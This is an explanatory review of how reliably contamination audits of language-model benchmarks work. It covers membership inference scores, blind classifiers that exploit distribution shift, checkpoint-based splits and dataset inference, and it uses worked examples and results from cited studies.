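# How reliable are tests for benchmark contamination in language models when test data and scale change?

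## What a contamination audit claims and how it can be wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Developers publish the percentage that a language model answers correctly, and other people use that number to compare models. Benchmark contamination means that items from the benchmark, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. A contaminated score may partly reflect recall of the answers, and a reader who has only the score cannot tell how much. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answer key.

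A contamination audit is an attempt to tell such cases apart. Sometimes the auditor can search the training data. More often the developer keeps the data private, and the auditor has to infer its contents from the model's behavior.

### How training leaves a trace

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that do come next in the training data get higher probabilities. The probability of a whole text x of n tokens is the product of these steps:

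P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the four tokens of a short phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, then P(x) is their product, 0.009. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so auditors usually average the negative logarithms of the token probabilities instead. They call this average the loss, and here it is 1.18. If training on the phrase raises the four probabilities to 0.6, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.67.

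Many tests look for some version of this drop. But an auditor can measure the loss only after training, and does not know what the same model's loss would have been without the item. Simple wording or a familiar subject also produces a low loss. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, their survey of 50 papers on detection.

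### How benchmark items get into training data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents six open models, lists three ways benchmark questions can get into training data: web pages that quote them, synthetic data that another model generated from them, and public datasets that include them. The K2 Team, which built the models, searched its training data for copies of benchmark questions and removed 88,625 documents. Most of the matches came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

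Later stages of training can contaminate a model in the same ways. After initial training on web-scale text, developers fine-tune the model on smaller collections of worked problems and conversations, and question banks are a natural source for these. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples from its fine-tuning data. These samples made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of all the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

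Some benchmarks are built from problems that were already public. The problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, go online every year, and *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 set. Access controls give only limited protection. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of new benchmarks spread quickly to code repositories, forums and derivative datasets, from which even restricted items can reach a training corpus. Angulo and colleagues add that a private test set blocks only direct contamination, where the test items themselves are in the training data. The training data may still contain the published case reports from which experts wrote the questions, and a model with web access may look up the answers during the test. Most research on detection concerns direct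 contamination.

### Three claims that audits mix

"The model is contaminated" can mean that one item was in the training data, that a dataset was, or that the published score is too high, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

For a single item x, Fu and colleagues define a function f(M, x) that equals 1 if the training data of model M contain some text that counts as the same item as x, and 0 otherwise. An item is called exposed here if f(M, x) = 1, whether or not the exposure changed the score. Exposed items are members of the training data, and clean items are non-members. The auditor must decide what counts as the same item. The K2 Team's search starts a match only when eight tokens in a row match, and it misses paraphrases and translations. NVIDIA's pipeline tries to catch both, so it could flag a corpus that the K2 Team's search passes.

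For a dataset, Fu and colleagues distinguish full contamination, where every item was in the training data, from partial contamination, where at least one was. The difference between the two can be large. If NVIDIA had left its 20,671 samples in place, recall of the matching questions could have raised a score pooled over all the questions in the 30 benchmarks by at most six percentage points, and by less if the model would have answered some of them correctly anyway.

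A score is inflated if exposure to the test data made it higher than it would otherwise have been, so proof of exposure alone does not show that a score is inflated.

All three claims appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, each with a known human fix. Given only the identifier of one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the task text and the fix word for word, which is good evidence of contamination for that task. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could do something similar for some tasks. OpenAI concluded from this that contamination was partial, meaning the models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

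To argue that contamination had also inflated scores, OpenAI pointed to 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible but that its own GPT-5.2 had solved. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both that parameter and the software release that introduced it. This makes inflation likely, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and has since re-examined that one too. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

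### What an auditor can consult

The tests an auditor can run depend on their access. Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can also compute token probabilities and generate text, so more people can run the tests in the lower rows of this table than those in the upper rows.

| Access | Family of test | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Overlap search | Passages that match benchmark items in wording or meaning |
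| Model weights | Activation probing | Differences between exposed and clean items in the model's internal activity |
| Token probabilities | Membership inference | Signs that one particular text was in the training data |
| Token probabilities | Dataset inference | Weak signs of membership that add up over many texts |
| Token probabilities | Order tests | A higher probability for the published order of the items than for shuffled orders |
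| Token probabilities | Inserted markers | A high probability for a string that the author planted in the data |
| Token probabilities | Added examples | Lower confidence in a text when other items from its dataset come first |
| Text output only | Completion | The ability to finish a truncated question or recall its details |
| Text output only | Score comparison | Better results on old items than on comparable new ones |

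Few outsiders have the access that the top rows require. Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data. The kind of probing that *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes requires the model's weights. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Tells* that the commercial interfaces to frontier models expose few or no token probabilities. They designed a test that needs only text output and tried it on five recent models through such interfaces, but got no clear result for any of them.

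What an audit can show also depends on the auditor's access. A search of the training data can find a benchmark item, but it cannot show that the item changed a model's answer. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that auditors should report "no contamination detected" as a result about one method at one level of access, not as evidence that the corpus is clean.

### Error rates in a small example

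In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an auditor knows that 100 of 200 items were in the training data and the other 100 were not. A test gives each item a score, and a higher score is a stronger sign that it was in the training data.

| Test score | Exposed items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30 | 2 |
| High | 30 | 8 |
| Low | 25 | 30 |
| Very low | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

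Suppose the auditor flags every item that scores high or very high. The auditor then flags ten clean items, which are false positives, and misses forty exposed items, which are false negatives. The test's power, the probability that it flags an exposed item, is 60%. Flagging only very high scores would cut the false positives to two but lower the power to 30%.

Researchers often summarize a test with a single number that does not depend on the cut-off, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random exposed item scores above a random clean one, counting ties as half. The table's 100 exposed and 100 clean items form 10,000 pairs. The exposed item is in the higher band in 7,140 pairs and ties in 1,950, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5.

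A test can have a high AUROC, which is not an error rate, and still perform poorly at the cut-off an auditor needs. Lau and colleagues compared how well their text-only test and CoDeC, a test of the added-examples family, distinguish whole datasets that were in the training data from those that were not. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.952 for their test and 0.961 for CoDeC. But with false positives held to 5%, their test detected 89.3% of the datasets in the training data and CoDeC detected 69.8%.

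The p-value of a result is the probability that clean data would produce one at least as extreme. Two of the 100 clean items score very high, so a very high score has a p-value of about 0.02. A high score has a p-value of 0.10. The p-value differs from the probability that an item is clean, which also depends on how many of the tested items were exposed. Of the 32 items with very high scores, two (6%) are clean, and that share would be much larger if only a few of the tested items had been exposed. A large p-value does not show that an item is clean, because 40 of the exposed items score low or very low and so have p-values of 0.40 or more.

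*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value is calculated as if every assumption behind the test were true, including the hypothesis of interest. A very small p-value indicates that at least one of these assumptions is probably false, but not which one.

### When the comparison set differs

The assumption most likely to fail in a contamination audit is about the comparison set. A real auditor has no labels showing which items were in the training data, so they compare the suspect items with items they believe were absent from training. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) explain in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that the p-value of a dataset-level test is meaningful only if the comparison set is unseen and comes from the same distribution as the suspect set. Apart from whether the model saw the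 items in training, any systematic difference between the two sets, in date, topic, style or difficulty, is a distribution shift.

Lau and colleagues illustrate their method with a text about semiconductor testers from a known training corpus and an unseen 2025 patent text about antenna packages. A model may predict the first text better because it trained on it, because the second uses newer vocabulary, or because drafting habits changed in between. They list such differences between texts among the limitations of their comparisons.

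In the worked example, suppose the suspect items are all clean but have simpler wording than the comparison items, so that 30 in 100 of them score high or very high instead of 10. The auditor would mistake the excess for exposure. If the suspect items are instead harder to predict than the comparison items, the auditor can miss real exposure.

### Three meanings of scale

"Scale" can refer to the number of benchmark items, model parameters or training tokens, and any of these may differ from the values at which an audit was tested.

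An audit's statistical power depends on the number of items. Suppose exposure raises the share of flagged items from 10% to 15%. In a benchmark of 30 items, the size of one year's AIME, the expected count rises from 3 to 4.5, a difference well within the range of chance. With 2,000 items it rises from 200 to 300, which chance almost never produces. But a distribution shift that raised the share from 10% to 15% would be just as statistically significant at 2,000 items, because adding items reduces noise without correcting a bad comparison set. Greenland and colleagues warn more generally that in large studies even small violations of the assumptions can produce significant results.

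The other two quantities, parameter count and number of training tokens, describe the model and need not rise together. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has about 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training stage, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family was trained on about 22 trillion. A statement that contamination is harder or easier to detect "at scale" is therefore incomplete unless the quantity is specified.

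Researchers have validated most detectors under favorable conditions. Zarzecki and colleagues describe the usual setting as large, uniform text collections and models with a single training stage, typically the Pythia research models and the Pile, the public corpus used to train them. Auditors use the same detectors on benchmarks of a few hundred or a few thousand items, and on models that have gone through several further rounds of training. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three detectors under conditions closer to real audits, and 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. The false positive rate and power reported in a paper apply to the texts and models used in its experiments, and may change with different texts and models.

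## Scores for single items and the mismatched data that made them look accurate

In 2023 and 2024, researchers published many membership inference scores for single texts, and several seemed to work well, with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.9. When other groups repeated the tests on better-matched texts, most of that accuracy disappeared.

### Five ways to score an item

The loss on token i of a text x is ℓᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares five scores based on this loss. For each score, a lower value is a stronger sign that the text was in the training data.

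| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average loss | L(x) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n |
| Min-K% Prob | The average of ℓᵢ over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities |
| zlib ratio | L(x) / (size of x after compression with zlib) |
| Reference model | L(x) − L_ref(x), where L_ref is the loss under a second model |
| Neighbour comparison | L(x) − (average loss of m slightly altered copies of x) |

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob. Its hypothesis is that an unseen text probably contains a few words with very low probabilities, while a seen text contains fewer. The score therefore ignores tokens that almost any model would predict.

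The last three scores try to correct for how predictable the text itself is. The zlib ratio divides by the text's size after compression with the program zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so dividing by its small compressed size offsets some of the advantage it gets from being easy to predict. The reference-model score is the difference between the tested model's loss and the loss of a second model that did not train on the text. Each loss is the logarithm of a perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, so the difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

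Neighbour comparison checks a model's loss on a text against its loss on slightly altered copies, so it needs no second model of the same kind. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) used BERT, a small model that fills gaps in sentences, to make 100 copies of each text, each with one word replaced. If the copies are about as natural as the original, a much lower loss on the original suggests that the tested model trained on it.

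Their experiments also show how much the results of a reference-model test depend on the reference model's training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on news summaries and held false positives to 1%. The test detected 18.9% of the members when the reference model was trained on other summaries from the same collection and news categories. It detected only 4.9% when the summaries came from other news categories, compared with 8.3% for neighbour comparison and 3.5% for the plain loss. Auditors of commercial models rarely have a reference model whose training data closely matches that of the model they are testing. Duan and colleagues tried several public models as references and found that most worked poorly.

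### Why an easy text looks familiar

The next table shows average loss and Min-K% Prob for two five-word sentences. The probabilities are invented, each word counts as one token, and K is 40, so Min-K% Prob averages over the two least likely words.

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Average loss | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tungsten melts at 3,422 degrees", before training on it | 0.01, 0.2, 0.8, 0.02, 0.9 | 2.09 | 4.26 |
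| The same sentence, after training on it | 0.01, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 | 1.55 | 3.11 |
| "Thank you very much indeed", never in the training data | 0.05, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.24 | 2.65 |

Training on the tungsten sentence lowers both of its scores, as it should. But the unseen thank-you sentence still scores lower on both, so an auditor who flags the lower-scoring sentence picks the wrong one. Before the model trained on either sentence, the tungsten sentence's average loss was 0.85 higher, and training on it reduced that gap by only 0.54.

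A good reference model would fix this. If it gave the tungsten sentence a loss of 2.05 and the thank-you sentence 1.30, the differences would be −0.50 and −0.06, and the seen sentence would stand out.

Real texts vary in the same way. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity on YouTube subtitles with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The average was 13.2 for subtitles in the training data and 12.7 for unseen ones, with standard deviations of 16.0 and 10.6. The seen texts were slightly harder to predict on average, and the spread within each group was much larger than the difference between the averages. When they took seen and unseen texts from different domains, the AUROC was high if the seen domain was easier to predict and low if it was harder.

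Min-K% Prob reduces the problem but does not remove it. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data. Language models write text using tokens to which they give high probabilities. Huang, Wang and colleagues found in *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption* that this text also misleads existing tests, even when it comes from a different model than the one being tested.

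Fu and colleagues surveyed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions behind these scores. Three are that a model should give a seen text a higher probability than it gives unseen texts, than it gives near copies of that text, or than another model gives the same text. The other five concern what a model can reproduce and how its answers vary, for instance that it can complete a seen text word for word. Drawing on earlier critiques and their own experiments, they concluded that six of the eight can fail. They did not test the assumptions that a model can fill in a masked detail of a seen item, or that its benchmark score drops when someone alters the items.

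### WikiMIA and classifiers that never consult the model

To measure how accurate a score is, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* chose them by date. Its test set, WikiMIA, takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. If a model was trained on Wikipedia between those dates, its training data probably includes the first group and cannot include the second. The paper tested excerpts of several lengths, from 32 to 256, on models such as LLaMA and Pythia.

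The labels are sound, but the gap in dates is also a distribution shift. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building blind classifiers, which classify text without querying the model. The simplest one extracted the dates in each WikiMIA excerpt and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. With false positives at 5%, it detected 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which did use a model. A classifier trained on word counts reached 94.7%.

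Das and colleagues repeated this on seven more datasets, rebuilding some that were not public. On every one, a blind classifier did better than the best published attack.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
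| Temporal arXiv (research papers) | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (older books) | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

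Some of the margins are tiny, but a blind classifier only has to match the attack. If it separates the groups equally well using text alone, the attack's result is no evidence that the attack detected training.

Even papers from consecutive months differed in wording. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a string connected with a conference deadline.

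Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a similar check on six datasets and listed the words that distinguished the two groups in each. Their word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years, and 0.94 on BookMIA, where contractions such as "didn't" helped. On the Gutenberg books, the AUROC was almost 1.0, although the books' original publication years were similarly distributed in the two groups. This was largely due to template text that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, adds at the start and end of each file. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUROC was still 0.89. On the other three datasets, which contain research papers, abstracts and forum posts, it was 0.60 to 0.69.

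Researchers have kept using WikiMIA. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks evaluated on it or on similarly built datasets, and *Gap-K%* (2026) tested its new score on both WikiMIA and a better-matched dataset.

### The reversal test

Blind classifiers show that the groups are separable, but not whether a given attack only exploits that difference or also detects real exposure. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found a direct way to check this for Min-K% Prob on the Pythia models in *LLM Dataset Inference*.

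Researchers kept WikiMIA's newer pages and replaced the older ones with Wikipedia text from the validation split of the Pile, which the developers had held out of training. Neither group had been in the training data, so a membership test should have scored about 0.5. Min-K% Prob scored about 0.7, close to its result on the original WikiMIA. An auditor using this comparison set would have wrongly reported that the model was trained on the held-out Wikipedia text.

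Maini and colleagues also compared Wikipedia text from the Pile's training and validation sets, which comes from the same period. The AUROC was about 0.5. On research papers and web text from the Pile it was near 0.4, so the validation texts tended to look more like training data than the actual training texts did. Repeating the test with different random samples gave AUROCs from 0.4 to 0.7, so a single run on one small sample is hard to trust.

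*Pandora's White-Box* (2024) suggests that the idea behind Min-K% Prob seemed to work because newer pages contain new names and terms, which have low probabilities in an older model. Unseen text from the same period as the training data doesn't have these extra unlikely words.

### Overlap blurs the line between seen and unseen

Duan and colleagues ran all five scores on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using the Pile's training and test splits. No score reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. For text sampled from the whole Pile, the AUROC of the average-loss score rose only from 0.503 on the smallest model to 0.513 on the largest. The reference-model score did best, rising from 0.511 to 0.558.

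When Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created after August 2023, the results improved sharply. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the reference-model score rose from 0.579 to 0.796 and the average-loss score from 0.516 to 0.680, with no change to the model. They could not reproduce the earlier studies exactly, so they did not conclude that dates explained all of the earlier success.

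The paper measures the shift by n-gram overlap, the share of an unseen text's n-word sequences that also occur in the training data. For seven-word sequences, the newer Wikipedia articles had an average overlap of 13.9%. For the ordinary unseen articles, the paper gives 32.5% in one place and 39.3% in another. For GitHub code, the average was 76.9%. A model may therefore have trained on much of an "unseen" text in pieces, because other documents contain the same licences, quotations or stock phrases.

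Removing non-members that overlap heavily with the training data can bring back the kind of shift that a random split removes. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, AUROC rose from 0.512 to 0.792 for Min-K% Prob on medical papers and from 0.690 to 0.908 for the zlib ratio on GitHub code. They warned that this filter selects the texts least like the training data. Meeus and colleagues later confirmed the problem with their blind classifier, which scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on the Pile's original random splits but reached 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code on the strictly filtered sets. With a looser filter, the classifier stayed near 0.5 on every source except GitHub, and on those other sources none of the attacks they ran, including five recent ones, clearly beat guessing.

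Overlap also causes false negatives. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in texts from the training data and applied the average-loss test with a cut-off that flagged 10% of true non-members. The test flagged none of the altered texts. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged about 2.5% of the texts. This is a serious problem for benchmark auditors, who also need to catch close variants of an item.

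### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

Developers usually shuffle the training data and save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, during training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a checkpoint from partway through training to define two groups of texts. Members were texts the model had already processed, and non-members were texts that came later in the shuffled order. Because the shuffle assigned texts to the groups at random, the groups should differ only in whether the model had seen them.

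Wang and colleagues used the Pythia models' checkpoint at step 97,000, near the end of the first pass through the data. Members came from any earlier step and non-members from the next 1,500 steps. They did the same with a 7-billion-parameter model from OLMo, a family of fully open models. Four kinds of blind classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on these splits, as expected if the groups match. They then ran six published attacks.

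| Attack | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| zlib ratio | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| MoPe | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.493 | – |
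| ReCaLL | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.521 |

Min-K%++ compares each token's probability with those of the alternatives at that position. MoPe adds noise to the model's parameters and measures how much the loss rises, and ReCaLL measures how the loss changes when unseen text is placed before the item. None of the AUROCs differs clearly from 0.5, which is chance level, and they do not rise with the number of parameters.

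Each figure is based on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and has a standard error of about 0.013. The experiment rules out a strong signal in typical pretraining text, but it could easily miss a true AUROC of 0.52. A signal that weak is useless for judging one item, though an auditor may be able to pool it over many. Wang and colleagues also note that some kinds of text, such as GitHub code, may be easier to detect than average, and that attacks that train many reference models, which need much more compute, have had some success.

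This method suits research better than auditing because it requires the training data, its exact order and a saved checkpoint. The developers of most models, including Llama and Qwen, do not publish all three.

### Source code and the Poisoned Chalice competition

Source code is a hard test for probability-based scores because much of a file is standard syntax that any code model predicts well. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect which code files had been in a model's training data. Entrants had full access to the models' weights and internal activity. They developed their methods on two StarCoder2 models, and the organizers ran the final test on new files, using StarCoder2-3B and Mellum, a model the entrants had not seen.

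The winner, SERSEM, had an AUROC of 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum. It gives less weight to boilerplate and more to comments, long names, text strings and odd formatting. It also uses the model's internal activity. The other entry and three standard attacks, including average loss and Min-K% Prob, scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

SERSEM's lead is large, but its cause is uncertain because of how the data were selected. The members came from one code collection and the non-members from another. To remove obvious differences, the organizers trained a word-count classifier to separate the two and kept only the files it got wrong. But if the classifier got every remaining file wrong, reversing its answers would get every one right. Word counts could therefore still separate the groups, and a method trained on labelled files could have learned to use them. Good results on Mellum do not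 rule this out, because its test files were built in a similar way. A new blind classifier, trained and tested on the final files, would show how much of the 0.77 can be reached without using the language model.

### What single-item scores achieve on matched data

The broadest test on matched data so far is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It used the open OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, and nine kinds of text from different stages of their training. The researchers first removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Because this can create a shift between members and non-members, they then picked members to match the remaining non-members in vocabulary and length and, where possible, in date and quality. A blind word-count classifier scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on every kind of text.

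The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, had the highest average AUROC (0.68) of the 15 that needed no labelled examples. The average over all the attacks was 0.58. The best attack trained on labelled members and non-members also reached 0.68, but it fell to 0.61 on kinds of text that were missing from its training examples. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, an attack with an AUROC of 0.68 detects about 16% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, which is too few to support a claim about any one benchmark item.

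Accuracy varied widely between kinds of text. The eight better attacks had a mean AUROC of 0.50 for research papers, 0.57 for mathematical web pages and 0.62 for general web text. Their mean was 0.88 for problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems whose training portion the developers had deliberately included in the training data. The zlib ratio reached 0.99 for these problems on the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.00 on the newer OLMo 3 model of the same size.

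Repetition does not explain the gap, because the model saw each general web text in the test about nine times and each GSM8K problem only about six. Mathematical content does not explain it either, because the figure for mathematical web pages was low. Fu and colleagues had found similarly uneven results after fine-tuning. With one medical model, perplexity separated seen from unseen items almost perfectly on one dataset (AUROC 0.994) but poorly on another (0.589).

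This is encouraging for benchmark audits, because many benchmarks consist of short, uniform problems like those in GSM8K. But the result depended on having unseen problems from the same source. Shi and colleagues also tested mismatched sets on seven of the nine kinds of text, not including GSM8K. They kept the same non-members but chose the members at random, matching only number and length. The AUROC of every attack they compared changed significantly on several kinds of text, by as much as 0.42. On the mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUROC for perplexity by 0.29 and lowered it for the zlib ratio by 0.31. Two standard scores may therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same texts when the comparison set is mismatched.

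## Pooling items into a test of a whole dataset

Even when a membership score is too weak to judge one item, its average over thousands of items may still differ clearly between seen and unseen texts. Dataset inference tests whether the pooled scores of a suspect set look more like those of training data than the scores of a comparison set do.

Maini and colleagues proposed LLM Dataset Inference, the best-known version for language models, in the paper that contains the reversal test. In their running example, an author suspects that a developer trained a model on the author's published books, and uses unpublished drafts as the comparison set. In a benchmark audit, the suspect set is the published benchmark, and the comparison set is similar questions that the developer cannot have seen.

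### The procedure

1. The auditor randomly splits the suspect set and the comparison set into halves, A and B.
2. The auditor computes 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves. These include perplexity, Min-K% Prob, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models, and changes in perplexity after typos, deletions or synonym swaps. Many of the 52 overlap.
3. A linear regression on the A halves learns to predict 0 for suspect texts and 1 for comparison texts. The result is a weight for each score.
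4. The auditor uses these weights to give each text in the B halves one combined score. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the comparison texts, by more than chance would usually produce.

The test needs a regression because no single score works on every kind of text. Scores based on altered copies helped with Common Crawl, a large web archive, but not with OpenWebText2, another web collection, where perplexity was more useful. The test needs separate B halves because a regression with 52 weights can find some difference between almost any two samples by chance.

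One random split might be lucky, so Maini and colleagues repeat the test on ten splits and combine the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

They report a detection if the result is below 0.1. This rule is stricter than it looks, because ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096 and ten of 0.02 combine to 0.18.

### The original validation

Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models and 20 subsets of the Pile. They compared 1,000 texts from each subset's training split with 1,000 from its validation split. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below 0.1 on every subset and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough to get a p-value below 0.1 on more than half of the subsets.

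To look for false positives, they compared two groups of 500 unseen texts from the validation split. All 20 p-values were above 0.1, but zero errors in 20 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 14%. Both groups also came from the same split, so this check could not reveal errors caused by a distribution shift.

A test with high power on the Pile may not have high power on benchmarks. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) compared its own test with LLM Dataset Inference on contaminated benchmarks. LLM Dataset Inference gave significant results on only two, TriviaQA and MMLU, even though its comparison set consisted of extra test examples.

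### How a small shift becomes a significant result

Consider a single score for which higher values are a stronger sign of training. Suppose exposure raises the suspect set's average score by d, and a distribution shift raises it by b. If each set has n independent items and the scores have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). Dividing the expected difference by this standard error gives the approximate t-statistic:

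t ≈ ((d + b) / σ) × √(n / 2)

The formula contains only the sum of d and b, so the test cannot separate them. Adding items raises the power to detect exposure, but it also raises the false positive rate if b is above zero.

Suppose the model never saw the suspect set, so d is zero, and the shift is 0.07 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this shift gives an AUROC of only 0.52.

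| Items per side | Expected t | p-value at that t | Chance of p < 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.57 | 0.06 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 4.95 | 0.0000004 | over 99.9% |

If the comparison set matched perfectly, the last column would be 10% in every row. With a shift of 0.07, an auditor with 10,000 items per side would almost certainly report contamination that isn't there. The stricter rule for ten splits helps only at moderate sample sizes. If all ten splits gave the same p-value, the rule would cut the false positive rate at 1,000 items from 61% to about 23%, but at 10,000 items the rate would still be above 99%.

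A blind classifier may not reveal the problem, because with 1,000 texts per side, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.52 can easily look like guessing.

For a single fixed score, a shift in the opposite direction makes b negative and hides real exposure. In LLM Dataset Inference, the same shift can cause a false positive, because the regression can give each weight either sign. High perplexity is normally a sign that a text is unseen, but if the suspect texts are harder to predict than the comparison texts, the regression can learn that high perplexity marks the suspect set. The t-test on the B halves then detects the same difference, and the method treats it as evidence of training. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure for comparison texts written by a language model, which are often easier to predict than human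 writing.

An older form of dataset inference, designed to catch stolen image classifiers, also produced false positives. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) randomly divided CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, between two parties. The method flagged the second party's model as stolen, with high confidence, although that model had trained on none of the first party's images. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found both false positives and false negatives. The method failed to flag a model that a thief had trained on the stolen data using a common technique for making classifiers robust.

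### A false positive on one author's blog

Zhao and colleagues tested LLM Dataset Inference under conditions that seem ideal. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, all newer than the Pile, so the 410-million-parameter Pythia model could not have seen them in its original training. They shuffled the posts, fine-tuned the model on 450 of them, and divided the rest into a suspect set and a comparison set. The model had trained on neither set, so the correct result was no detection.

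They then trained a small text classifier to separate the suspect posts from the comparison posts. With five passages from each post, its AUROC was 0.520, close to guessing, but LLM Dataset Inference still gave a false positive, with a p-value of 0.002. With 10 to 25 passages per post, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.532 and 0.586, and every p-value was below 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to each post having its own topic and vocabulary. Because they assigned the posts at random, the two groups of posts differed by chance rather than systematically. An ordinary t-test can allow for chance differences only if the items it counts are independent, and passages from the same post are not.

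Suppose the scores of two passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.2. With 25 passages per post, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the one the t-test uses, and a nominal false positive rate of 5% becomes about 25%. If passages from one post are in both A and B, the regression can also learn the vocabulary of the suspect posts in A and detect the same vocabulary in B. Benchmarks have the same weakness when many questions share a reading passage or a template.

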